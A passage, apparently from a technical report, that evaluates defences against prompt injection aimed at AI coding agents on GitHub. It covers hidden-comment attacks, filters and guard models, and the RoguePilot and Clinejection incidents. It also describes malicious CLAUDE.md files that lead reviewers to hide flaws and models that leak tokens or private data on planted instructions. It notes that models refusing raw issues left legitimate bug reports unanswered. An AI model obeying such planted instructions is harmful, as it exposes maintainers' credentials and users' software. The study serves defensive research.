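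Luna, a small model, carried out eight attacks when given the raw text, one of them only partly. The other four models carried out none. Luna is also the fastest of the five, and a project might well choose a model like it for an agent that runs on every new issue. Seven of the eight attacks it carried out targeted triage agents. Luna carried out four of the eight attacks meant to forge an agent's verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets.

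No model complied with any attack once the comments were removed, but the study's design made that result almost certain. Nakibly and Babo had selected attacks whose instructions were in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the instructions. They also counted an action as compliance only if the same model did not take it in the stripped run, to exclude things the agent would have done anyway. The stripped runs do confirm that the hidden text caused Luna's eight failures, but they can't show how well stripping would work against an attacker who knows about it and writes the same request in visible text.

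Stripping hidden comments also helped the agents do legitimate work. Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 raw items and Sonnet to 16. With the comments removed, those counts fell to six and four. The refusals on raw items stopped the attacks, but they also left the visible bug reports unanswered, so an attacker could use a hidden comment just to stop an agent from handling an issue.

Each model gave only one response per item and version, so chance may have affected these numbers, and the models' instructions only approximated those that real projects use. Even if the 43 attacks were a random sample of a larger set, zero successes in 43 attempts would still be compatible with a success rate as high as about 8% (at 95% confidence). The replay is therefore encouraging for the four models that resisted, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that they would resist other such attacks.

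### What else disappears with the comments

A sanitiser that removed comments from the agent's copy of every item in the census would have changed 4.9 million texts to remove 43 attacks, about 114,000 texts per attack. Most of these changes would do little harm, because the comments are mainly notes to human editors, unused passages and markers for other software. The stored issue would not change, so people could still read the comments in the raw text.

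Removing hidden comments mainly harms projects that use them to communicate with their own agents. In one project, aidevops, several AI workers share a list of issues. To claim a job, a worker posts a hidden comment with its name and the time, waits eight seconds, and rereads the discussion. The worker with the earliest claim gets the job. If hidden comments were removed, two workers could miss each other's claims and start the same job. The project also puts hidden markers around its audit records so that its agents skip them. Without the markers, an agent might mistake an old record for part of its task.

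Nakibly and Babo found that a script reads 533 of the 1,519 markers, for instance to send an issue to a particular agent, and a model reads the other 986. Stripping the markers would break the cases where a model reads them, but the scripts should continue to work if they read the stored issue and the sanitiser cleans only the text for the model.

Removing hidden text would also remove restrictions on agents. The OpenHands projects use a hidden notice to keep agents out of a section of the pull request form that a person has to complete. An agent that did not see the notice might fill in the section and claim that a person had tested the change. Other teams use hidden comments to set the language of their AI reviewer, and 43 of the findings are requests for reviews in Japanese. A sanitiser that cleans only issues would leave most of these notices and settings in place, because they are usually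 in pull requests.

Projects can avoid much of this damage by moving their instructions elsewhere. A reviewer's language can go in a configuration file, and an approval can be a label that only maintainers can set. This is also safer, because anyone who can comment can type a copy of a hidden marker. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy a marker that a project used, and they didn't test whether the projects' software would accept a forgery. They recommend removing only outsiders' hidden text, which would leave the projects' own messages in place.

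Stripping everything does more harm as such coordination markers become more common. They rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 10.1 per million in September. The number of attacks showed no clear trend.

### RoguePilot and the filters that vendors use

A hidden comment in an issue can reach an assistant before the developer has asked it anything. Orca Security demonstrated this in GitHub Codespaces, a service that provides ready-made programming environments in the cloud. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, the service immediately sent the issue's description to the Copilot assistant inside it, so opening the codespace was enough to give a stranger's text to an agent with tools.

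Orca Security first tested a visible, harmless instruction about the style of Copilot's reply, and Copilot obeyed it. The researchers then moved their instructions into an HTML comment so that a developer would not notice them. In the full attack, they got Copilot to leak a token that gave them control of the repository. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had fixed the flaw, which Orca Security calls RoguePilot. SecurityWeek had described an earlier case in which hidden comments could influence Copilot's answers to other users.

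The harmless test shows that the attack did not depend on hidden text. A sanitiser would have forced the attacker to write the instructions where the developer might read them before opening the codespace. That is useful, but the assistant might still follow a visible instruction that nobody notices. Orca Security recommends that vendors stop sending issue text to agents automatically.

GitHub and Anthropic both document filters for hidden text. For Copilot cloud agent, GitHub removes HTML comments and other hidden characters because, according to its security principles for AI agents, an agent should receive only what maintainers can clearly see. GitHub says in those principles that it attempts to remove masked text, which does not guarantee that it always succeeds.

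Nakibly and Babo found only GitHub's filter in use, but Anthropic has one too. Its Claude Code Action removes HTML comments, invisible characters, hidden HTML attributes, HTML entities (codes that a browser turns into characters) and image descriptions, according to *Security*, the action's documentation. Removing image descriptions stops attackers from hiding text there, since a browser normally shows the picture instead, but it also removes an honest reporter's explanation of a screenshot. Anthropic warns that people may find new ways around the filter. It advises maintainers to check the raw text of outsiders' contributions before Claude processes it, but checking every issue this way would mean doing much of the sanitiser's work by hand.

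These filters clean only the text that passes through them. If a workflow cleans an issue before putting it in the prompt, but the agent fetches the issue again with a command-line tool, the agent may receive the hidden text. Maintainers who build their own workflow need to apply the filter to everything the agent can fetch, including older issues and their comments.

### The date issue after stripping

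The date library's sanitiser leaves parts 1 to 4 and removes part 5, so the agent never has to decide whether to obey it.

The attacker can file the issue again with part 5 in visible text. If a maintainer reads each issue before assigning it, they will probably notice a request for an access token, so the sanitiser makes the attack considerably harder. It helps much less when a triage agent starts automatically, because hiding the request then only keeps people from noticing it afterwards. The visible version reaches the agent just as quickly, and a maintainer who spots it an hour later may find the token already posted.

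Stripping invisible text can stop a malicious specification if the author hides the harmful part. In the Kings_Herald issue, it would have removed the million points and left the new command. Nothing in part 4 needed to be hidden, so the recommendation of `tzshort` reaches the agent unchanged.

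## Detecting or rewriting injected instructions before the agent reads them

When injected instructions are in visible text, a filter has to identify them from their wording. Some filters search for suspicious phrases, some use a model to block suspicious text, and others use a model to delete or rewrite it.

To compare them, suppose part 2 of the visible issue begins "Run the following command" and gives `python -c "import datelib; print(datelib.parse('1 March 2026, 09:00 JST'))"`. In part 3, the author adds that the parser should "return exactly" midnight UTC for this date. In part 5, the author writes that AI agents working on the issue must include their access token in their reply.

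### Keyword rules

A keyword filter converts the raw issue text to a standard form, for instance by putting everything in lower case, and searches it for each phrase on a list. If it finds one, it blocks the issue or deletes the sentence containing the phrase. The filter uses almost no compute, and a maintainer can always see which phrase caused the block.

A rule for "access token" catches part 5, but the attacker can get around it by asking for "the value of GITHUB_TOKEN" or by writing in Portuguese. A rule for "run the following command" would catch some attacks, but it also matches part 2. The filter could then block the issue, which leaves the agent with nothing, or delete the matching sentence, which leaves a line of Python with no explanation, though the agent may guess what the line is for.

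Nakibly and Babo tried keyword matching with 3,721 phrases on a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. After they set aside text from repository owners and AI review tools, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "return exactly" or "new instructions", so part 3 of the date issue could have matched as well. Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of sanitisers and injection detectors. About a third of the false matches therefore came from people discussing or testing security, whose reports a project needs.

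Quoted attacks are a problem for more sophisticated filters too. If a filter lets them through, an attacker can present part 5 as a quotation in a fake vulnerability report. If it blocks them, it also blocks reports of real vulnerabilities.

### Guard models that block the whole text

A classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores a passage, and the system blocks the passage if the score is above a threshold the developer chooses. A guard model does the same job but can be a larger language model that answers a question about the text.

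*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two guard models, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, as filters for command-line agents. The guard checked each piece of text that might contain an attack and had to answer with one word, "malicious" or "benign", depending on whether the text was "attempting to override instructions or inject malicious behavior". If the answer was "malicious", the agent received a fixed placeholder instead of the text.

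With this design, the guard can correctly flag part 5 and still make the agent useless. If the guard checks the date issue as one text and detects the request for a token, the placeholder replaces the whole issue, including the symptom and the reproduction command. A developer could have the guard check each paragraph separately. The command would then remain when part 5 is removed, but the guard would have to judge "Run the following command" without the bug report that explains it.

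Blocking whole texts also lets attackers disrupt the agent's work. If the filter checks an issue together with its comments, a stranger could post an obvious injection under somebody else's bug report, and the agent would never receive the report.

Qwen Guard and Llama Guard did not stop many attacks either. Nguyen and colleagues placed attacks in files, settings and terminal output that agents read during ordinary software tasks. They tested defences on 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable there. Without a defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 43.8% with Qwen Guard and 44.0% with Llama Guard.

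Developers made both guards to check chatbot conversations, which probably explains much of the failure. In one attack, the attacker tells the agent to lower a package's version number. In another, the attacker asks for a version of a common library that has a known vulnerability. Like the request for `tzshort`, neither sounds dangerous unless the reader knows the project. These tests did not use issue text, so the exact percentages may not carry over to bug reports.

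### Models that delete the suspect passage

A filter can avoid losing the whole issue if it removes only the attack. PromptArmor, a method that Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed, does this with an ordinary language model and a careful prompt:

1. The filter gives the text to a guardrail model, which may be the same model that the agent uses, and asks whether it contains an injected prompt.
2. If the answer is yes, the guardrail model copies out the injected passage.
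3. A program finds that passage in the original text and deletes it.
4. The agent receives what remains.

Models often change spaces or punctuation when they copy text, so in step 3 the program searches for the copied words in order and allows any characters between them.

On the date issue, the guardrail model should copy out part 5, and the agent should receive the first four parts with the reproduction command intact. Even after a correct detection, the deletion could go wrong in two ways. If the model writes "credential" where the attacker wrote "token", the program finds no match and deletes nothing. If the model copies out both "Run the following command" and part 5, the search pattern could match everything from one to the other, and the program would also delete the Python command, the wanted behaviour and the request for `tzshort`.

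Such failures seem to have been rare in Shi and colleagues' tests. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data. For each of its 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they tried four common attack wordings and counted the attack as successful if any worked.

| Filter | Clean texts flagged | Injected texts missed | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
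|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |

DataSentinel checks text by giving it to a model along with an instruction to repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel treats that as a sign that the text has hijacked the model. It rarely flagged clean text but missed almost half of the injections. ProtectAI's classifier, a small model trained to detect prompt injection, wrongly flagged many clean texts and missed many injections.

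GPT-4.1 was also the agent in these tests. It followed over half of the attacks, but found nearly all of them when Shi and colleagues asked it to look for them. Detection does require a capable enough model, however. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, flagged 62.6% of clean texts, and when it reasoned before answering, it missed 75.7% of the injected ones. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no mistakes in either mode. These results suggest that a project shouldn't use a tiny model to check every new issue cheaply.

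### Models that paraphrase everything

A paraphraser does not have to find the attack. Nguyen and colleagues had a model rewrite each text as neutral, factual information before the agent read it. They told the model to remove commands and instruction-like language but keep code blocks, file paths, structured data and numbers unchanged.

If the reporter put the reproduction command in a code block, it reaches the agent unchanged. The sentence "Run the following command" may become "The following command reproduces the fault", which is just as useful. Part 3 is harder to rewrite because the demand for an error on unknown abbreviations is an instruction, so a strict paraphraser would remove part of the specification. A more lenient one might write "The author wants the parser to raise an error", but it could also write "The author recommends the package `tzshort`", and a helpful agent would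 probably follow both.

The exception for code also helps attackers. They can put a harmful command in a code block and describe it as the way to reproduce the bug, and the paraphraser's instructions then require it to preserve the command exactly.

Paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate by 16.3 percentage points in Nguyen and colleagues' test. But for two of the five models, attack success rose, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. These increases may be due to chance or uneven coverage, since the paraphrasing runs for four of the models used only seven of the ten tasks. A paraphraser could also make an attack more convincing by turning a suspicious order into a calm statement about what the project requires.

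### Telling the filter what the agent is for

A filter can make better decisions if it knows the agent's job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request to analyse an attack text may be legitimate for a security agent, while a travel-planning agent should never follow the same text. DataFilter, an existing filter, receives the user's instruction along with the outside text and uses the instruction to decide what looks injected and remove it.

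This is less helpful for a coding agent. The maintainer's instruction may be just "fix this issue", which gives the filter almost nothing outside the issue to compare it with. Copty and colleagues instead give the filter a profile of the agent, drawn from the organisation's policies and the agent's role and configuration. The profile lists permitted tasks, tools and data, and what the agent must never do. In their test, filtering with the profile protected against 85% of attacks, compared with 78% for DataFilter, and the agents did about as much legitimate work.

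The maintainers could write in the date library's profile that the agent repairs the parser and never publishes credentials. That would help the filter recognise part 5 in unfamiliar wording. The filter still could not decide whether to remove part 4, because adding a package is a normal step in repairing software. If the maintainers added "no new dependencies" to the profile, the filter would remove every request for a new package, including the good ones.

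### False alarms on real GitHub text

A filter that makes few mistakes on a benchmark can still produce almost entirely false alarms on GitHub, where attacks are much rarer. Half of a benchmark's examples may be attacks, compared with about one in 3.3 million items in the census of hidden text.

If one item in 3.3 million is an attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate items will probably catch that attack, but it will also raise about 3,300 false alarms. For false alarms to be no more common than attacks, the detector could wrongly flag only one legitimate item in 3.3 million. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of legitimate items on AgentDojo, which would mean about 18,000 false alarms per attack.

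The model that sorted the census shows the same effect. It labelled 1,019 items as attacks, not counting items whose hidden text came entirely from a project's template, and manual review confirmed only 32 of them. The model mistook only about one in 5,000 of all the items with hidden text for attacks, but those 987 mistakes made up 97% of its attack labels. It also put 11 real attacks in a milder category, for text that steers what an AI writes, so a filter that blocked only items labelled as attacks would have let them through. A filter that read the whole issue, rather than mainly the hidden text, might have done better.

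Attackers favour prominent projects, so these face a higher rate of attacks. Nakibly and Babo list four attacks on Google's gemini-cli, from number 21573 in March 2026 to number 28901 in August. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so this is four attacks in roughly 7,300 items, or about one in 2,000. At that rate, the same detector would raise only about two false alarms per attack.

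That estimate is rough. It covers one of the most heavily attacked projects over a period that begins and ends with an attack, which makes the rate look too high, but leaving out attacks in visible text makes it look too low. Because gemini-cli is itself an AI tool, its honest users are also likely to write about prompts, tokens and instructions. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of their reports, it would raise about 100 false alarms per attack.

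How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after one. If the date library receives 50 issues a month and its filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will have one false alarm every 20 months. The project loses almost nothing if the filter only keeps the flagged issue from the agent and leaves it for a person. A large site that sends every alarm to a security team would have far more trouble, because the team would spend nearly all its time on honest bug reports.

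### Legitimate instructions that filters remove

PromptArmor's low false positive rate was measured on AgentDojo, a benchmark with few legitimate instructions to mistake for attacks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDyn* that existing benchmarks rarely put helpful instructions in outside text, so a filter can score well by removing every instruction it finds. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads. An agent that fixes issues has to do this all the time.

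Li and colleagues built their benchmark to remove these shortcuts. It has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. To finish each one, the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text, much as a shopper must follow a notice to log in before paying. They combined the tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases, of which 180 concern GitHub. A GitHub task takes 6.3 steps on average, and the agent has 34 tools.

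Li and colleagues tested ten defences, including some that are not filters, and concluded that almost all were either too weak or blocked too much legitimate work. ProtectAI's classifier and a similar one, PIGuard, reduced the share of tasks completed to almost zero because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard2, another classifier, stopped too few attacks.

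This is strong evidence against using these classifiers on issues, which agents read for their instructions. It is weaker evidence about how well a more capable model could filter them. The comparison of defences used GPT-4o, now an old model, as the agent. It also used standard attacks that were not adapted to each defence, so its security results may be too favourable.

*RepoGuardBench* (2026) is closer to the date issue because it places attacks in issue bodies, as well as in READMEs, code comments, test logs and rule files, which contain a project's standing instructions to agents. It has 80 artificial repair tasks that each need a change to one file, and 14 hand-picked Python tasks that need changes to several. It covers five attack goals, all made harmless for the test.

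The benchmark's 2,340 runs covered four sizes of an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and eight lightweight defences. Some defences act on the text the agent reads and others on the actions it takes, and the two kinds failed in different ways. None of the five main defences was clearly better at preserving the repair work, though a real difference may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

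In the matched comparison, the smallest model never attempted the attacker's action, while the larger ones attempted it in 22%, 58% and 83% of cases. This is probably because a model must be fairly capable to carry out an instruction it finds in a file. A project that switches to a better coding model within such a family could therefore need a more effective filter. Attacks were most dangerous in code comments and rule files, so a filter that checks only the issue would miss the text that most often misled these models.

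### Attackers who know the filter

All these success rates depend on which attacks the testers tried. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object that researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attack not adapted to that defence. The paper covers 12 published defences, including filters, special prompts and models trained to resist attacks. Most of the original reports gave attack success rates near zero.

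Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences in four ways. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. In reinforcement learning, a second model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. Search-based attacks keep the most successful texts and use a model to vary them. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work.

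Attacks got past all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Two of the defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text so that the model can tell trusted material from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the adapted search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

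One of the successful texts looked like a routine notice about access rights. It claimed that the user's request needed a one-time check first and listed the attacker's actions as the steps of that check. An attacker could write part 5 the same way, as a permission check the agent must complete before running the tests. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar weakness in GPT-5, which often treated planted instructions as preparation for the user's task and carried out both.

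Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against attacks adapted to it, using a program that generates attack templates and improves them according to how well they work. The five best templates succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. Against agents with no defence, they succeeded in 37% of cases, compared with 70% for templates developed without PromptArmor. The program had therefore produced weaker attacks that still did not reliably get past the filter. PromptArmor may be robust, or the program may not have been good enough at searching. It is hard to know which without a stronger search or a test by skilled people.

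### Whether filters raise the attacker's costs

A defender can reply that a filter doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources and deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break. Most people who file malicious issues will not train a model to do it. If a filter forces them to spend days on one project, many will give up or choose another target.

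The reply holds for attackers who paste a standard text into many issues. PromptArmor stopped nearly all the standard attacks in AgentDojo, and a filter that did as well on GitHub would be worth having if it left legitimate issues alone. But some attackers in the census put in more effort. One filed the same request twice on a cryptography project and disguised the characters the second time, apparently to get past a filter.

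The filter probably adds little work for a determined attacker, who can copy the date library and its public workflow into a private repository, add the same filter and try different wordings there. The attacker then needs to post only the working version to the real project, so the maintainers never see the failed attempts that might have warned them. Microsoft suspected whoever wrote the telemetry issue of rehearsing in a similar way.

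Nguyen and colleagues' expenses give an idea of what such rehearsals cost. They recorded about $130 in fees for roughly 18,000 attack runs on commercial models, or less than a cent per run. Most of these models were small and cheap, but even at the researchers' highest limit of $3 per run, a thousand attempts would cost $3,000. A token that lets the attacker publish a popular package could easily be worth more than that, and a wording that gets past a widely used filter may work on every project that uses it.

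A maintainer can make it harder for attackers to test their injections in advance by keeping the filter's prompt and settings private, or by changing them from time to time. The attacker then has to test against a guessed version of the filter. This helps less when the filter is a vendor's product, because the attacker can open an account and test the real one.

For part 4, the filter adds almost no work for the attacker, because the request for `tzshort` needs no disguise. The attacker's main work is writing a package that looks useful.

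## Filtering by who wrote the text

A project can filter issues by the account that posted them instead of by their wording. An attacker can't change the result by rephrasing the text, so the filter can block the request for `tzshort` as easily as the request for a token. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the filter of this kind that GitHub built for its agentic workflows.

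An outsider can influence an agent by starting it, adding text it reads, changing text after a maintainer has approved it, or supplying the files that hold its standing instructions. A filter based on who wrote the text has to check all four.

### Who may start the agent

GitHub records each issue or comment author's relationship to the project, such as owner, member or collaborator. A workflow can check this before it starts the agent. In *Claude Code Review*, a workflow from the router software project OpenWrt, the agent starts only when an owner, member or collaborator writes "/claude" in a comment on a pull request. The workflow checks who gave the command, but anyone may have written the pull request.

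Some vendors build this check into their agents. By default, Anthropic's action starts only for users with write access. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the same rule for Copilot and a second check after Copilot pushes code. The project's workflows don't run on that code until somebody with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". Without this approval, code that Copilot wrote at a stranger's suggestion could run on the project's machines before anyone had looked at it.

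Bots complicate the check because OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions can both be set to let bots start the agent. Anthropic warns in *Security* that its action does not check the permissions of an allowed bot. If a public project allows all bots, a stranger may be able to create one and use it to start the agent with a prompt of their choice. Allowing only one trusted bot is safer, but attackers can still exploit it. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that several popular projects let Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, start Claude. An attacker can make a request they control appear to come from Dependabot.

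A project that wants an agent to triage every new issue has to turn off the author check. Anthropic's action has a setting for this, but Anthropic labels it "RISKY" and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling.

### The open trigger at Cline

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used that setting in December 2025 to have Claude triage new issues in its own repository. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. The resulting weakness is known as Clinejection. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, who discovered it, and *Post-mortem*, written for Cline by Rizwan (2026), both describe what happened.

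On a copy of the repository, adnanthekhan put instructions in an issue title, and Claude Opus 4.5 carried them out in every attempt. The workflow's GitHub token could only read the code and write to issues. But the workflow shared a cache of build files with the job that published Cline's nightly releases, and that job held the publishing credentials. An attacker could therefore have used an issue title to compromise the software on users' machines.

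The researcher reported this on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version was available for about eight hours and installed an extra program, which Rizwan describes as legitimate and harmless.

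Neither account identifies an issue through which the thief obtained the token. The researcher found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly builds around the start of February, and considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in.

The default check for write access would have kept strangers from starting Cline's agent, but it would also have defeated the agent's purpose, which was to respond to issues from the public. After the disclosure, Cline removed its AI triage workflows. Rizwan says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell, and calls the old arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

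### Whose text the agent reads

Even when a member starts the agent, the agent may read comments and older issues from many other accounts. In GitHub's agentic workflows, a gateway intercepts the agent's requests to GitHub, assigns a trust level to each item in the response, and removes items below the project's chosen minimum. GitHub defines the levels as follows.

| Level | Main items at this level |
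|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots |
| `unapproved` | Items from earlier contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Items from everyone else, including people with no association with the project |
| `blocked` | Items from accounts the project has blocked, which the agent never receives |

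The default minimum on public repositories is `approved`. If the author of the date issue has no association with the library, the gateway removes the whole issue, including the symptom and the reproduction command. GitHub suggests the lower minimum `unapproved` for community triage, and its example of an automated maintenance agent uses that level so that the agent can read contributors' issues. The gateway would still remove the date issue, because reporting a bug does not make its author a contributor. Only `none` lets the issue through, and GitHub advises projects that choose `none` to review the agent's output before applying it.

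A maintainer can also let in a single item. If the project has set up an approval label such as `human-reviewed`, adding it to the date issue raises the issue to `approved`. A thumbs-up does the same if an optional setting is on. Another label can exclude an item even if its author is a member. The gateway logs everything it removes, so a maintainer can look up why the agent missed a report.

Anthropic's action has a simpler control, a list of accounts whose comments Claude receives. This works well when a maintainer wrote the issue and strangers only commented on it. The agent can do the task from the maintainer's text, and an injection in a stranger's comment never reaches it. However, the agent may miss useful comments, such as one from another user who found that the parser also drops "CET".

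### Text that changes after approval

A maintainer approves the text present at the time, but the issue's author can edit it later and other people can add comments. GitHub Next gives more trust to a merged commit partly because nobody can change it afterwards. Suppose the date issue at first contains only parts 1 to 3, and the author adds the recommendation of `tzshort` after a maintainer has read it and added the approval label. GitHub's listed rules for calculating an item's trust level use the label but not the time of the last edit. A project that relies on labels should therefore check that nobody has edited the issue since a maintainer labelled it.

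Anthropic's action checks that the person who started the run has write access, and it leaves out comments posted after a cutoff, the moment the run was started. Sood explains in *Claude Code Action Bug* that in version 1.0.185 these two checks referred to different events. The action checked the permissions of whoever had originally started the run, but somebody else could move the cutoff to a later time. Jha shows in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write* that a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can neither change code nor start Claude, could therefore get new text into a run that a maintainer had authorised. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, at 7.5 out of 10.

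A workflow can avoid this kind of mistake by saving a copy of the issue at the moment of approval and giving the agent only that copy. The workflow must also prevent the agent from fetching the current version.

### Configuration files from an unmerged contribution

Coding agents also take instructions from files in the repository. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, OpenAI's Codex reads `AGENTS.md`, and Google's Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. Maintainers use these files to explain how to run the tests or which style to follow, so the agent treats them as instructions from the project. Issue text and pull request descriptions carry less authority because the workflow passes them to the model as material for the task.

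This ranking fails when an agent reviews a pull request, because the workflow first downloads the project with the proposed changes already applied. If an outsider's pull request adds or changes `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code loads the outsider's version as the project's instructions before the review begins. The model cannot tell that the project's owners did not write it, so the outsider's text has the project's authority before any maintainer has accepted it.

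Isbarov and colleagues tested this and other attacks with GitInject, a program that creates a throwaway repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attack and inspects the result. They ran eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one high-severity attack succeeded against each provider.

Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 combinations of attack, model and task in live workflows and compared the results with the predictions of simulated tests. Fourteen combinations worked in live runs, but the simulation based on AgentDojo classified ten of those 14 as safe. It could not reproduce details such as the credential that a workflow leaves on the runner.

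In one scenario, a pull request adds a security module to a web application. The module compares secret codes in a way that lets an attacker learn them by timing the responses. The pull request also adds a `CLAUDE.md` file containing the claim that a separate security team reviews such comparisons and an instruction that the reviewer should not flag them. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Haiku 4.5 reported the flaw in any of its five runs. Claude did report it in a comparison run without the file. Someone who wanted the date library to adopt `tzshort` could try the same method by opening a pull request that adds the package and a file with instructions for the reviewer to ignore new dependencies.

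The same malicious instructions worked more often in a configuration file than in a pull request's description. Isbarov and colleagues compared the two using two attacks on each of the seven models that had obeyed a malicious configuration file. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked through the file and failed through the description. The exact wording didn't matter in tests on Sonnet 4.5, where ten paraphrases of each of two attacks all succeeded through the file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both, so a maintainer can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

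Two of the Claude attacks also worked through the file in all five runs on GitLab, another code-hosting site, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This suggests the weakness lies in how the agent loads its files, although the evidence outside GitHub comes from a single agent.

Only two of the eleven scenarios used issue text. In one, the issue asked for the GitHub token, and the attack failed against every workflow and model that Isbarov and colleagues tried. In the other, an issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request asked for a list of the owner's private repositories. Cline's sample workflow, running the small model GPT-4o-mini, posted the list in all five runs. Anyone could start that workflow by mentioning "@cline" in a comment. Checking the commenter's association with the repository would have kept strangers from starting it, but a member who typed "@cline" under the same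 issue would still have given the agent the attacker's text.

### What the countermeasures stop and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several countermeasures against nine attacks and on five legitimate review tasks. Four of the attacks try to make the reviewer overlook a fault. Another, which they call denial of wallet, makes the agent run up charges by giving it a very long text and asking for a long answer. They estimate that one such pull request costs the project $1.11 if the agent complies and $0.32 if it refuses.

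| Countermeasure | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeed | Which attacks remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Leave no GitHub credential in the downloaded folder | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Overlooked faults, theft of Google's API key, charges |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Overlooked faults, charges |
| Remove Markdown files from the download | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the description, charges |
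| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, but the agent cannot merge the change itself |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Credential, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | Overlooked fault through the description, charges |
| The same three measures plus trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

The author check has the best result of any single measure, but the choice of attacks guaranteed it. All nine came in pull requests from accounts outside the trusted list, so the agent never ran. The check lost only one of five tasks here, but on a project where most pull requests come from outsiders, it would leave most of them without an automatic review. The table also does not measure protection against issue text, because Isbarov and colleagues left the two issue attacks out of this comparison.

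The author check also does not protect against a malicious configuration file that a maintainer has already merged. The agent would load that file on every later run, including one that a maintainer starts in order to fix the date parser.

Removing Markdown files is a crude way to exclude an outsider's instructions, because it also removes documentation that the reviewer may need. It may also miss some instructions, since Gemini CLI can load commands from another type of file and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these routes, but they expect the list of files to keep growing as vendors add features.

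A better solution is to take the configuration from the branch that the maintainers control, so that the agent keeps the project's real instructions, and to use the outsider's branch only as material to review. According to *Security*, Anthropic's main action restores the project's configuration this way, but the simpler component that developers can use to build their own action does not. Anthropic also recommends putting the outsider's files in a separate subfolder when a workflow runs with the project's secrets. Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

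### When a maintainer passes on a stranger's request

When a maintainer assigns an outsider's issue to the agent, a trusted member starts the run, but a stranger wrote the specification. In its security principles for agents, GitHub asks who gave the order in such a case.

The maintainer may intend to approve only the parser repair in the date issue. GitHub's labels and reactions cannot express that because they apply to an entire issue or comment, so approving the date issue approves part 4 along with the symptom.

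The maintainer could instead write a new issue that contains only the parts they have checked. The author filter would let this text through and exclude the original. This protects against a malicious specification, since the maintainer has to decide to include `tzshort`. But it takes time for every bug report, and a maintainer in a hurry may paste the stranger's text unchanged. The filter would then treat all of it as the maintainer's words.

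Copilot partly guards against careless assignments. According to Microsoft, the person who assigned the task cannot approve the resulting pull request, so a project that requires an approval needs a second person to look at the change.

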